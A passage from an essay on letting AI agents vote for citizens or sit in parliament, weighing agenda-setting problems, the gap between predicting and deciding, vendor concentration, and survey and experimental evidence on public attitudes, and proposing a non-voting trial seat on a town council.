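Even agents that represented voters' preferences perfectly would face Condorcet's problem. When groups rank spending on judges, spending on nurses and tax cuts differently, the winner can depend on which pair is voted on first, and the rankings alone don't settle that order. Somebody would also have to write the bills, and could combine a popular tax cut with an unpopular change to planning law in a single vote. Replacing the people who vote in parliament would therefore not necessarily replace those who control what it votes on.

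Legislators also sometimes change their minds. A member who supports a new prison may hear evidence in committee that it would flood, and then propose a different site. An agent trained on its owner's past opinions predicts what the owner thinks before hearing that evidence. It could also try to predict how the owner would react to the evidence, but the owner would not have heard it, and neighbours whose agents voted on the prison might never have discussed it.

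Harel and Perl's objection applies to the agents in a weaker form. If opinion polls became perfectly accurate, a country could save money by cancelling its elections and installing whoever the polls said would win. The result would be the same, but most people would probably feel that somebody had taken their vote away. An agent predicts what a voter would probably decide, which is different from letting her decide at the ballot box, where she can surprise everyone, including herself.

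This objection is much weaker when the citizen reads a summary of the bill and approves the agent's proposal. The citizen is then voting with a machine's advice, which is a form of direct democracy. An agent that votes for years while the citizen ignores it is closer to a machine legislator. The citizen can still remove it, but that power is poor protection if citizens forget they have it, particularly when a few companies supply most of the agents and one update could shift millions of votes.

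Hidalgo's idea may be more useful as advice to elected representatives. Before a vote, a member could see how her constituents' agents would have voted and how reliable the predictions were for different groups. She could follow the predictions or explain why she hadn't. The errors in the prison example might then embarrass her somewhat at a public meeting, but the human members would still decide where to build the prison.

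### What people tell pollsters

*European Tech Insights 2021*, a survey by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, questioned 2,769 people in 11 countries. It asked whether they would support reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI system with access to respondents' data. Among Europeans, 51% said yes.

Support was 75% in China, 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, but 69% of respondents in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States were opposed. The samples averaged about 250 people per country, and even a random sample of that size could easily miss a country's true figure by six percentage points.

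The question also combined two proposals, so someone who wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes whatever they thought of AI. When the same centre asked in 2019 about letting AI make important decisions on running the country, about a quarter of Europeans were in favour. The change in wording probably explains much of the difference, so the two surveys don't show that support doubled in two years. Both surveys also came before ChatGPT, when most respondents had little experience of the kind of system that might be given a seat in parliament today.

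In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich randomly assigned 572 participants to read about EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants then rated how much citizens could take part in the decisions, how good the process was, and how good its results would be.

Respondents rated politicians alone highest for letting citizens take part. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI in the quality of the process or its results, but tended to consider AI alone less legitimate. This resembles the experiments on judges, in which human review closed most of the gap in perceived fairness. The ratings also suggest that people think adding AI gives citizens less say, even when they expect the decision to turn out just as well.

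*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets et al., 2024) also found that British participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than people have. AI candidates have received few votes. AI Steve received 179, but this is poor evidence of what people think about AI, because unknown independents of every kind tend to lose badly.

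All these studies asked people to imagine a machine in government. A town council could learn more by giving a model a non-voting seat for a year. The council would publish the model's position and reasons on every motion before the councillors voted, and at the end of the year residents could compare the model's record with the councillors'. The council could ask the same residents before and after the trial whether the model should get a vote. The trial would have to include some motions more divisive than the one about stolen water meters.
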